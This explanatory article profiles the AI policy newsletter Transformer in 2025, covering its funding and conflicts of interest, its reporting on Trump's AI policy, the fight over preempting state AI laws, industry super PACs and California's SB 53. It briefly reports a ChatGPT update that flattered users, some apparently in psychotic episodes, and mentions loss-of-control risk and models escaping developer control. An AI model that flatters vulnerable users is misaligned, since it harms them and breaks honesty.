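# The newsletter Transformer in 2025: its coverage of Trump's AI policy, state AI laws and the safety of AI companies

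## How Transformer worked, who paid for it and how its audience grew

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Shakeel Hashim edits it from London. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters who cover AI. Transformer's main product is Transformer Weekly, a free briefing emailed to subscribers every Friday.

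In 2025, the Trump administration rewrote federal AI policy, Congress debated whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, California enacted a safety law for the most capable models, and OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Hashim covered these events partly for people who were involved in them. He had advised AI safety organisations on communications, and Transformer's main funder also funds AI safety work and advocacy. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't make a story wrong.

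Transformer exists because its staff think there is a "non-negligible" chance, as its About page puts it, that transformative AI (AI capable enough to reshape society radically) is close. They do not claim to know how likely it is or when it might come, but they think the odds over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously.

### From a private email to a newsletter

Hashim was a journalist and editor at The Economist, the technology site Protocol and the financial news company Finimize. He was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its donors rank the risks of advanced AI among their highest priorities.

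For about a year he sent a private weekly summary of AI news to people in government, academia and nonprofits. He opened it to everyone in 2024, no later than 8 September. In Transformer's launch post he called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", on the model of The Economist, and said its opinions were that AI is a very big deal and that "we need to regulate it". He also listed his conflicts of interest, including his past work for AI safety groups, and conceded that "the potential for bias is there".

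Hashim gave his clearest explanation of why he thought such a newsletter was necessary in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan recorded shortly before the 2024 US election and released in January 2025. He argued that journalism puts too few resources into AI. The big American papers now have AI reporters, but those reporters told him that far more happens than they can cover, and a struggling industry cannot afford to hire more. He also thought journalists were too quick to dismiss what AI might become. Many AI researchers think that AI able to do nearly everything a human can is possible and perhaps imminent, while most journalists, in Hashim's experience, think this is marketing hype. He called their scepticism "very justified", since technologists have made such claims before and been wrong, but he wanted reporters to treat the claim as a hypothetical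 and ask what would happen to the economy or politics if such a system arrived in two years.

Filan compared coverage of AI to coverage of people who expect the end times. Magazines run sympathetic profiles of them, but no columnist asks which presidential candidate would bring the second coming sooner. Hashim agreed that AI coverage was much the same, and said it would stay that way until journalists absorbed the idea themselves rather than reporting on the people who hold it. More money would ease the first complaint. The second is an editorial position that affects which stories look important. A newsroom that starts from Hashim's hypothesis will give more space to a missing safety report than one that thinks the hypothesis is hype.

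### Inside a weekly edition

Transformer's 12 December 2025 edition, *We're in the dumbest timeline*, opened with three one-line items under "Need to know": President Trump had signed an executive order on state AI laws, New York's governor wanted to rewrite the state's AI safety bill, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. In "The big story", the signed column that followed, Hashim argued that the administration was getting the worst of all worlds by both letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China and trying to scare states out of regulating AI. Scaring states out of regulating is a form of preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state law.

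"The discourse" collects quotations and follows a short list of the week's articles on the site. That week Hashim quoted the researcher Tim Dettmers at length, arguing that human-level AI "will not happen", then named three people who had disagreed but did not give their arguments.

The "Policy" section is for people who work in government. Its account of the executive order covers a task force to sue states, a threat to withhold federal broadband money, and what had changed since a leaked draft. The section also covers chips, bills in Congress, a warning to AI companies from 42 state attorneys general, and news from Britain and the EU. "Influence" tracks the people trying to shape policy. It reported that a group of political action committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had announced its first candidate ads, and that OpenAI had filed a ballot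 measure on chatbot safety in California. Transformer added that the measure "appears designed to compete with" a stricter one, wording that marks the claim as an inference.

"Industry" covers the frontier labs (the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and their chip suppliers, company by company. Most of it is about deals and products, but it also includes safety news, such as OpenAI's statement that its latest models were approaching the "high" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. "Moves" lists who has changed jobs, "Research" gives papers and surveys a line or two each, and the edition ends with miscellaneous links and a meme.

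Very little of this is original reporting. Most items summarize another outlet's story and link to it, which is why the word "reportedly" appears so often. Hashim had told Filan that he aimed for "only really a sentence on each thing". Transformer published its own reporting in separate articles, such as Issie Lapowsky's exclusive that week on the New York bill.

In the December edition, Hashim's signature separates his opinion column from the news items below it, and the column makes stronger claims than the facts in the edition support. Hashim wrote that the chip decision rested on "clearly incorrect data" about Chinese manufacturing, while the policy section described the White House's reported estimate of Huawei's output as "significantly higher than forecast by industry experts". He also wrote that China's only bottleneck, computing power, was "now removed", though the news item said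 that sales were limited to approved customers. He called the executive order "possibly unconstitutional" without giving a reason, and a reader asked for one below the column.

Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, from about 2 May, has much the same structure, with "Top stories" in place of the column and no research section. Its voice is different, because Hashim wrote in the first person throughout and put his opinions among the news bullets. After describing how OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, including some who seemed to be having psychotic episodes, he added as "My two cents" that the rollout was "extremely irresponsible". He also wrote that Meta went on the attack "in true Meta fashion". A week earlier he had written that a government report on generative AI was, from a quick skim, "not very interesting".

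By December the newsletter looked more like a newspaper, with comment at the top and news below, though it still included asides (the Pope "continues to have wise AI takes"). The new layout made its verdicts harder to judge. In May the verdict on ChatGPT came straight after the examples and OpenAI's own explanation, so readers could judge it immediately, but in December the evidence came several screens after the verdict.

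### Transformer 2.0

Hashim advertised for his first two colleagues, a managing editor and a reporter, in April 2025. The managing editor's advertised salary was between $100,000 and $145,000. In September he announced "Transformer 2.0", which the relaunch post describes as a change from a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" to a team of reporters and editors.

Jasper Jackson joined from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who trained as a neuroscientist and had worked at Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter and first wrote about the fight over California's SB 53. Jamie Condliffe, formerly of The New York Times and MIT Technology Review, took charge of a new section for outside opinion, which opened with an article by Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar. Freelancers Jonathan Stein and James Ball wrote features, Stein on whether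 chips could report their own location to thwart smugglers and Ball on the often misguided argument about AI's environmental impact.

Subscribers would notice less of this than visitors to the site. Hashim promised them two emails a week by default and occasionally three, consisting of the Friday briefing and one or two articles. Transformer published more often on its site, where the list of recent articles shows eight pieces between 18 and 30 December 2025, including only one weekly briefing and one gift guide.

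The relaunch also changed Transformer's stated views. In 2024 Hashim had listed the need for regulation among his firm beliefs. The core views that Transformer published in September 2025 cover only the chance of transformative AI and its risks, and the staff hoped to host "vibrant debate" on other questions. An opponent of regulation could now write for Transformer without contradicting its core views, though Hashim expressed his own opinions no less forcefully than before, as the December column shows.

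Transformer continued to hire. In *We're hiring a policy reporter*, Hashim advertised for someone in Washington to start in early 2026, with a deadline of 3 December. The weekly kept its new format, and in October 2026 *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still opened with "Need to know" and "The big story".

### How many people read it

Every public figure for the audience comes from Transformer or its publisher. Hashim put the private summary's readership at "hundreds" in 2024 and wrote of "thousands" of sign-ups at the relaunch in September 2025. That same month, the Tarbell Center (2025) gave a figure of "6,000+ subscribers" on a fundraising page at Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects. Nobody has published a more exact count for 2025. The latest figure is from 9 April 2026, when *We're hiring a Head of Audience* (Transformer, 2026) reported over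 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington.

Taken at face value, that is a rise of about 80% in seven months. It fell well short of the plan on Tarbell's fundraising page, which was to take Transformer past 40,000 subscribers in 2026, with a staff of five, if donors gave another $6.4 million for Tarbell's programmes as a whole. By April 2026, the goal for the end of the year was 20,000. Transformer also bought some of its growth through "ongoing LinkedIn campaigns" for paid acquisition, which it wanted its new head of audience to manage.

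Transformer is meant to inform decision-makers, so who subscribes matters more than how many people do, but the evidence on who subscribes is even weaker. Hashim told Filan that "quite a lot of policymakers" read the weekly, along with many journalists and people in AI, but Transformer has not published a breakdown of its readers. Tarbell listed the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times among the outlets that had cited Transformer, and outsiders can check those citations.

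### The money and the Semafor story

Transformer took no advertising or sponsorship in 2025 and relied on grants. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving late in the year. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in grants to Tarbell as a whole between 2022 and September 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89%, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave another 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $150,000. The database does not list Transformer's share separately.

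Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) sets out its rules on independence. Funders do not choose or review stories, and when a story reports on a funder or quotes someone who works for one, Transformer discloses the relationship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in AI funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Friendships do not have to be disclosed. Transformer gives anyone it criticises a chance to respond before publication.

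These rules are ordinary for a newsroom and stricter than some, but they cover only funders, not other organisations that the same funders support. The May edition ended with a notice for a workshop on AI policy careers run by Horizon, an institute that places fellows in Washington offices. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. Transformer did not mention the connection, and its later rules would not have required it to. Because one foundation supports so many of the groups that reporters in this field quote, ties like this probably come up more often than stories about the foundation itself.

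Tarbell also runs a fellowship that pays early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms. That autumn, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argued that the fellows' stories tended to echo the worries of Tarbell's donors. The conservative outlet reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare them with the work of other AI reporters in the same newsrooms, so the review cannot show that the funding affected the coverage.

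The media reporter Max Tani (2025) published the fuller account, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, in Semafor on 7 December. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had written about OpenAI's legal demands against nonprofits that criticised the company. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the story's funding, not its reporting, because the Future of Life Institute appeared in the story and was one of Tarbell's donors. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

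Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He found it "telling" that OpenAI went after the reporting's backers and left its findings alone. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed that the fellows answer to editors there. Tani reported no case of a donor steering a story, and credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought that editors "may want to think twice" about journalists on the payroll of a group with a point of view. (Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow itself, and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.)

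OpenAI was right that NBC's readers should have known about the link, but the link was indirect. The Future of Life Institute earmarked its $150,000 for a separate programme of reporting grants to established journalists, not for the fellowship (*Tarbell*, 2025). The grant could have freed up other money for the fellowship, but the institute was not directly paying the NBC fellow's salary.

Transformer covered the affair in its 12 December edition, under "Influence". Hashim told readers that Semafor had reported on potential conflicts of interest in the fellowship, identified Tarbell as his publisher and quoted Crosson's defence. He noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and people tied to the industry's political committees had quickly amplified the piece. The edition's opening column also criticised Sacks. Hashim did not mention the NBC article that had prompted OpenAI's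 complaint, the article's link to the Future of Life Institute or the disclosure that NBC had added.

Tani's story was about the fellowship, and Crosson's best argument does not apply to Transformer. A fellow at Bloomberg has a Bloomberg editor, whom Tarbell does not employ, but Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team. Transformer's independence depends on its own written policy and on the conduct of the people who wrote it. The dispute did not slow Tarbell down. The following October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell was pledging to spend that sum by the end of 2027, through a new fund for newsrooms and other reporting projects.

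### Handling mistakes

Transformer promises to publish corrections as soon as it can, to mark what it changed and when, and to repeat any serious correction to a newsletter in a later edition. Before those rules existed, Hashim responded to an objection in *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*, from late April 2025. He had accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a proper model card, the document in which a company reports a model's capabilities and safety test results. Readers pointed out that the commitments Google had made at the White House did not say when such results had to appear. Hashim published the point and granted that "one could argue that no promises have been broken", but wrote "I'm not sure this changes much" because the results are supposed to help users understand a model they are already using. He acknowledged the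 weakness in his case but understated it, since breaking a promise is a more serious charge than breaking its spirit.

The same edition included a searchable dashboard of the 10,068 public comments that the White House had published on its planned AI strategy. Hashim had AI models summarise every comment, which produced more summaries than one editor could have checked. He labelled them as machine-made and linked to the originals, so readers could check some of the summaries themselves. The standards that followed in September allow AI tools for research, drafting and editing, but require their output to be fact-checked like everything else.

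A single edition can contain well over a hundred short items, and small errors get through. The December briefing called Fidji Simo "OpenAI CEO", but Simo ran the company's applications business and Sam Altman was chief executive. Hashim also made at least one large error of judgement in 2025, about how the Senate would vote on blocking state AI laws. On 26 December Transformer published Ford's list of the year's worst and funniest AI takes, with a subtitle that named Mark Zuckerberg, the AI critic Gary Marcus "and ... ourselves".

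## The Trump administration's AI policy and the fight to override state AI laws

Hashim spent much of 2025 criticising the Trump administration, though it briefly won him over in July. He was more consistent on the preemption of state AI laws, opposing nearly every version of it, but his predictions about who would win were much less steady.

### Chips, CAISI and the Action Plan

The administration began by undoing Biden's policies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the "diffusion rule", which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. In June it changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hashim reported in Transformer's 6 June edition, *The moratorium fight continues*, that CAISI would do much the same work as before, including testing for cyber, biological and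 chemical dangers. He also cited the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noted that the announcement left out loss of control, the risk that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Hashim had expected it to ignore the risks of AI altogether, and wrote in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that he was surprised it did not. He liked its support for research on interpreting and controlling models, its backing for chip export controls, and its proposal that institutions with federal funding screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also noted that the plan avoided the subject of artificial general intelligence (AGI), did not require companies to test their models, and did not set a research budget. Trump made the administration's case for the plan in terms of power, writing in the preamble that AI could "reshape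 the global balance of power" (quoted by Carvao (2025) in an opinion piece that day).

Hashim wrote that almost everyone he had spoken to was pleasantly surprised. The four people he quoted all worked for groups concerned with AI's risks or its regulation, so this reaction came from a fairly small circle. Hashim was also relieved that the plan contained no full moratorium on state AI laws. But the plan already contained two of the tools that Trump would use against those laws in December. Hashim mentioned one, an instruction to agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when handing out money. He left out the other, the idea that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) might override state laws under the Communications Act. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI and one of the four people quoted, returned to that idea in November. *Legal Issues Raised by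 the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) found almost no legal support for it.

Hashim disliked most of the administration's chip policy. The July edition quoted Ben Buchanan, who had worked on export controls in the Biden White House, attacking the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. It did not mention that Buchanan was reportedly advising Anthropic, as Hashim had written in June. In December Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

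Hashim's column of 12 December, *We're in the dumbest timeline*, argued that people who wanted AI developed as fast as possible and people who were very afraid of it both had reason to dislike what Trump was doing. Transformer reported that even a founder of the accelerationist movement had condemned the chip sales, which Hashim thought gave away one of America's main advantages over China. The executive order on state laws, signed the night before, would not give companies the certainty they wanted. Hashim expected Democratic states to ignore it while it was contested in court, and he wrote that the AI industry had not asked for it.

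The administration had reasons for both decisions. White House analysts reportedly expected the Chinese company Huawei to make several million 910C chips in 2026. If that was right, China would have plenty of chips anyway, and a ban would mostly cost Nvidia sales, of which the government was now taking 25%. The dispute was therefore largely about how many chips Huawei would be able to make. In September Transformer had linked to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make millions of chips in 2025 but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold it back in 2026. The estimate supports Hashim's doubts about the White House figure for 2026, though it also shows that Huawei was a more serious producer than his column suggested.

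Trump complained that no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals" every time it wanted to do something, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). The order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added that a patchwork of laws is hardest on start-ups and that some states were forcing ideological bias into models. Hashim's column did not discuss these arguments. The objection to 50 approvals is reasonable, but he could have answered that an order that starts years of lawsuits does not give a start-up one rule to follow.

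### The moratorium

Congress had already tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium in that bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs.

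Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike from a reconciliation bill any provision that does not affect federal spending or revenue, or that affects them only incidentally. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule. A moratorium on state AI laws is regulation, so it looked likely to fail. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore attached it to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a fund of about $42.5 billion for extending internet access. States that wanted money under the new text would have to comply with the moratorium.

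Gabriel Weil, a law professor who was following the bill, told Transformer that the new funding was a "fig leaf". He thought the case against the Senate version was weaker than the case against the House's, but still expected the parliamentarian to reject it. In the 27 June edition, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Hashim reported that the parliamentarian had found the provision compliant, but he didn't mention Weil's forecast. She then reopened the discussion, apparently to make clear that a state breaking the moratorium would lose only its share of a new $500 million, not its share of the whole fund. Hashim wrote that with so little at stake, California and New York might decide to regulate AI and give up the money.

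His vote-counting in that edition was also good. He named six Republican senators who were unhappy with the moratorium and two more who were undecided. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors could strike it out if every Democrat joined them, which he wrote was possible. Three weeks earlier, he had wondered whether lawmakers would come to regret proposing the moratorium because of the coalitions it was building against them.

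### Hashim's bad call and his revised thesis

On Sunday 29 June Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, made a deal with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. On Monday Hashim complained on Twitter that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", but by the next day the moratorium had failed.

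Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published on 4 July, opens with his retraction ("Oops") and explains what he had missed. LawAI had published an analysis on Sunday night showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz then endorsed the amendment, and it passed 99–1 on 1 July. The margin is a poor measure of how many senators had opposed the moratorium, because Cruz, its sponsor, had given up on it before the vote.

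Hashim credited AI safety groups with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but he remained pessimistic. He argued that the vote was a win for opponents of the tech industry, not particularly for AI safety. Blackburn had been content with the moratorium as long as she thought it spared child-safety and likeness laws, and many of its other opponents also cared most about harms already happening. He bet that a moratorium only on extreme-risk laws like California's vetoed SB 1047 would have passed.

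Some other accounts of the vote match his view of the coalition. Fox News attributed the collapse to Senate Republicans who wanted oversight to protect consumers and workers. In his own edition, Hashim quoted Jason Hausenloy, who thought the moratorium had awakened a populist movement, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who agreed and was dismayed.

Hashim's account leaves out federalism, which weakens his bet. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had objected to "destroying federalism for 10 years", and half of the 260 state legislators who wrote to Congress against the moratorium were Republicans. The law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) also mentions resistance from governors and criticism from both parties. People who think Washington should not overrule the states would have had the same objection to a narrow moratorium.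 Hashim also relied heavily on one senator, Blackburn. His list included five other unhappy Republicans, enough to remove the provision with united Democrats, unless the compromise had satisfied some of them too.

### The SANDBOX Act and the deal Hashim rejected

In September, Cruz released a framework that called for preventing "burdensome" state AI laws. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that got in the way of their AI products. Companies would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. The waivers would renew by default for up to ten years in all, and the White House science adviser could overrule an agency that refused one.

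Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* is fairer than the title of the December column suggests. Hashim pointed out that hardly any federal rules applied to frontier labs, so the bill mattered more to companies using AI in medicine or finance. He accepted Thierer's argument that some rules in those fields were archaic. He liked the reporting requirements but thought ten years was far too long. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute claimed that the bill would make any AI regulation passed by Congress irrelevant. Hashim called this probably overstated but "directionally correct", and disclosed that the institute funded Transformer's publisher. He had quoted Kleinman on the Action Plan in July without a disclosure.

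By October people in AI safety were debating whether to make a deal with Cruz. The policy writer Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan in the White House, proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier models. They thought the advocates should hurry, because child safety and jobs would soon draw attention away from their concerns and the industry was about to spend heavily on elections.

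Hashim rejected this in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. His best argument was that preemption had failed to get 50 votes in July and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exceptions for child safety and other causes, and each exception would lose Republican votes. He also thought that if safety advocates abandoned their allies, they would have none the next time they needed them. He preferred a smaller deal, with federal rules on frontier safety in exchange for preemption on those issues alone.

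In July Hashim had thought success for AI safety on its own was still "rather distant". Now he wrote that its advocates were in a strong bargaining position and should "show some backbone". He had some grounds for changing his view, mainly the 60-vote problem and polls showing that voters wanted regulation. But he was giving strategic advice to one side, and readers on the other side had reason to discount it.

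### The leaked executive order

In November, House Republicans considered putting a moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Meanwhile, the White House prepared an executive order as its "Plan B", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in The Decoder's *Trump drafts executive order to block states from passing their own AI laws*. On 19 November, Transformer published the full text of the draft.

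The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported that the draft existed, and FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption* was based on a copy its reporters had seen. Transformer's exclusive was publishing the draft itself. That evening Matrice Jacobine (2025) shared it with readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, and someone used ChatGPT to turn the PDF into plain text and posted it as *Rumored Trump EO*. The next day Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, credited Hashim with noticing that one of the draft's legal arguments resembled a proposal from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the AI industry's largest investors. This is hard to reconcile with Hashim's claim three weeks later that the industry had not advocated for the order, although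 the industry may not have asked for an executive order even though Andreessen Horowitz had published a similar legal argument.

The White House appeared to pause the order while Congress tried to override state AI laws through the defence bill. That attempt failed, and Trump signed a revised version of the order on 11 December.

| Subject | Draft of 19 November | Order signed on 11 December |
|---|---|---|
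| Litigation task force | The attorney general sets one up within 30 days to challenge state AI laws | Almost unchanged |
| BEAD money | States whose AI laws the Commerce Department lists lose "non-deployment" funds | Almost unchanged, for laws listed as "onerous" |
| SB 53 | Criticises California's new law as "complex and burdensome" | Does not mention it; criticises only Colorado's law |
| Child safety | No exception | Proposals for a federal law must not override state child-safety laws |

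The draft also blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had accused Anthropic in nearly the same words in October. The signed order omitted this line too.

Hashim accurately called the final version "less inflammatory" but still meant to scare states. Most of the changes were to tone. California's law was no longer singled out, but the Commerce Department still had to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, and the FCC still had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The child-safety exception limited only what the White House could propose to Congress, and did not bind the task force or protect a state's broadband money. Transformer correctly described it as a limit on the legislative proposal but did not explain how little it covered.

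Bullock explained that a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the outcome depended on the lawsuits and the money. He thought lawsuits against the best-known laws would probably fail. Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they violate the Constitution. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about pork, that state laws are generally safe from this objection unless they deliberately favour in-state businesses. In IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies made the more basic objection that the Justice Department would be using lawsuits to create a federal standard that Congress had never passed.

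Bullock took the threat to funding more seriously. Under the moratorium, a state could have lost only its share of the new $500 million, and only if it had chosen to take the money. The order put non-deployment funds at risk for any state with a law the administration disfavoured. Those funds, which were for uses other than building networks, came to an estimated $21 billion or more. Bullock did not know whether this was legal. A federal court had just struck down similar conditions on transport grants, partly because they violated constitutional limits on the federal government's spending power. That ruling would have helped answer a reader who asked Hashim why the order was "possibly unconstitutional".

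### The industry's campaign

AI companies and their investors were also fighting state laws by other means. The largest effort was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections) backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Transformer's October article *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim expected such groups to campaign against two state legislators running for Congress, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York. Leading the Future later chose Bores as its first target.

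Hashim's 18 December investigation for Transformer, *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, traced many of the people involved to one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, ran Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto. Nathan Leamer, a former vice-president of the firm, ran Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, whose president on paper was another former employee. A third former employee had become an AI lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz. Several of them had also worked on the cryptocurrency industry's political campaign, and Build American AI was sending candidates a questionnaire much like the one crypto groups had used to score politicians.

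Hashim relied on company filings, tax records and lobbying registers, so other reporters can check the connections. The connections show that the campaign drew on a small group of people who knew each other, which is common in political consulting, but they don't establish that Targeted Victory directed it. Vlasto had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and one of the network's committees existed to support Democrats, so "GOP" describes the consultancy better than the campaign.

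The article is less convincing where it suggests that the ads had influence. Hashim wrote that one of the committees had spent $118,350 against Bores and that "shortly after" the ads began, Transformer learned that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering weakening Bores's AI bill. He offered no evidence that the ads had affected Hochul. In October he had argued that fears of these groups were exaggerated, because there was little proof that the crypto super PAC had swung elections. In January 2026 he reported that a nonprofit set up by Targeted Victory appeared to be a channel for funding the firm. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that by the summer Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on the midterm primaries. It also cited an NBC News report that the White House was unhappy with the industry's donations to the group, so the two campaigns against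 state laws were less united than they looked.

### Preemption in 2026

A year after the order, no statute had overridden state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hashim was only partly right in predicting that Democratic states would ignore the order while lawsuits dragged on. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, which replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, although its governor had wanted to be rid of the old law anyway. Minnesota has kept its ban on tools that make fake nude images of people. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026), but a federal judge refused to block it (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). In July the Federal Trade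 Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. In Congress the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) and leave most other state laws alone, which is close to the narrow bargain that Hashim recommended in October 2025. Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive even in those areas, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

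## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The fight over preemption was partly about two state measures on frontier model safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer covered both from the start. In *Scott Wiener gears up for round 2*, the edition of 10 January 2025, Hashim reported that Wiener had introduced SB 53 and Bores had announced the RAISE Act. SB 53 was then only a placeholder, declaring that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models. Hashim took the bill as confirmation that Wiener would try again after the defeat of SB 1047.

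### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that SB 1047 was much stricter than the law that replaced it. SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences.

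When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't take into account whether a system was used in a risky setting. Celia Ford left these reasons out of her September 2025 feature for Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and wrote that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". Her explanation became more plausible when Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, while SB 1047 would have stopped some releases, so he could reasonably have vetoed one and signed the other.

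After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published the final version in June 2025. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check. The group recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, and an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Senator Scott Wiener acknowledged that the group had not endorsed a bill, but on 9 July he used its recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies.

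Ford found it ironic that the report "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had vetoed. The comparison is fair for audits and whistleblowers, but she also noted that the report had no serious discussion of legal liability, the part of SB 1047 that the industry had fought hardest.

### What the law requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

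A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The law sets no standard for these measures. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

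When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a model card. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

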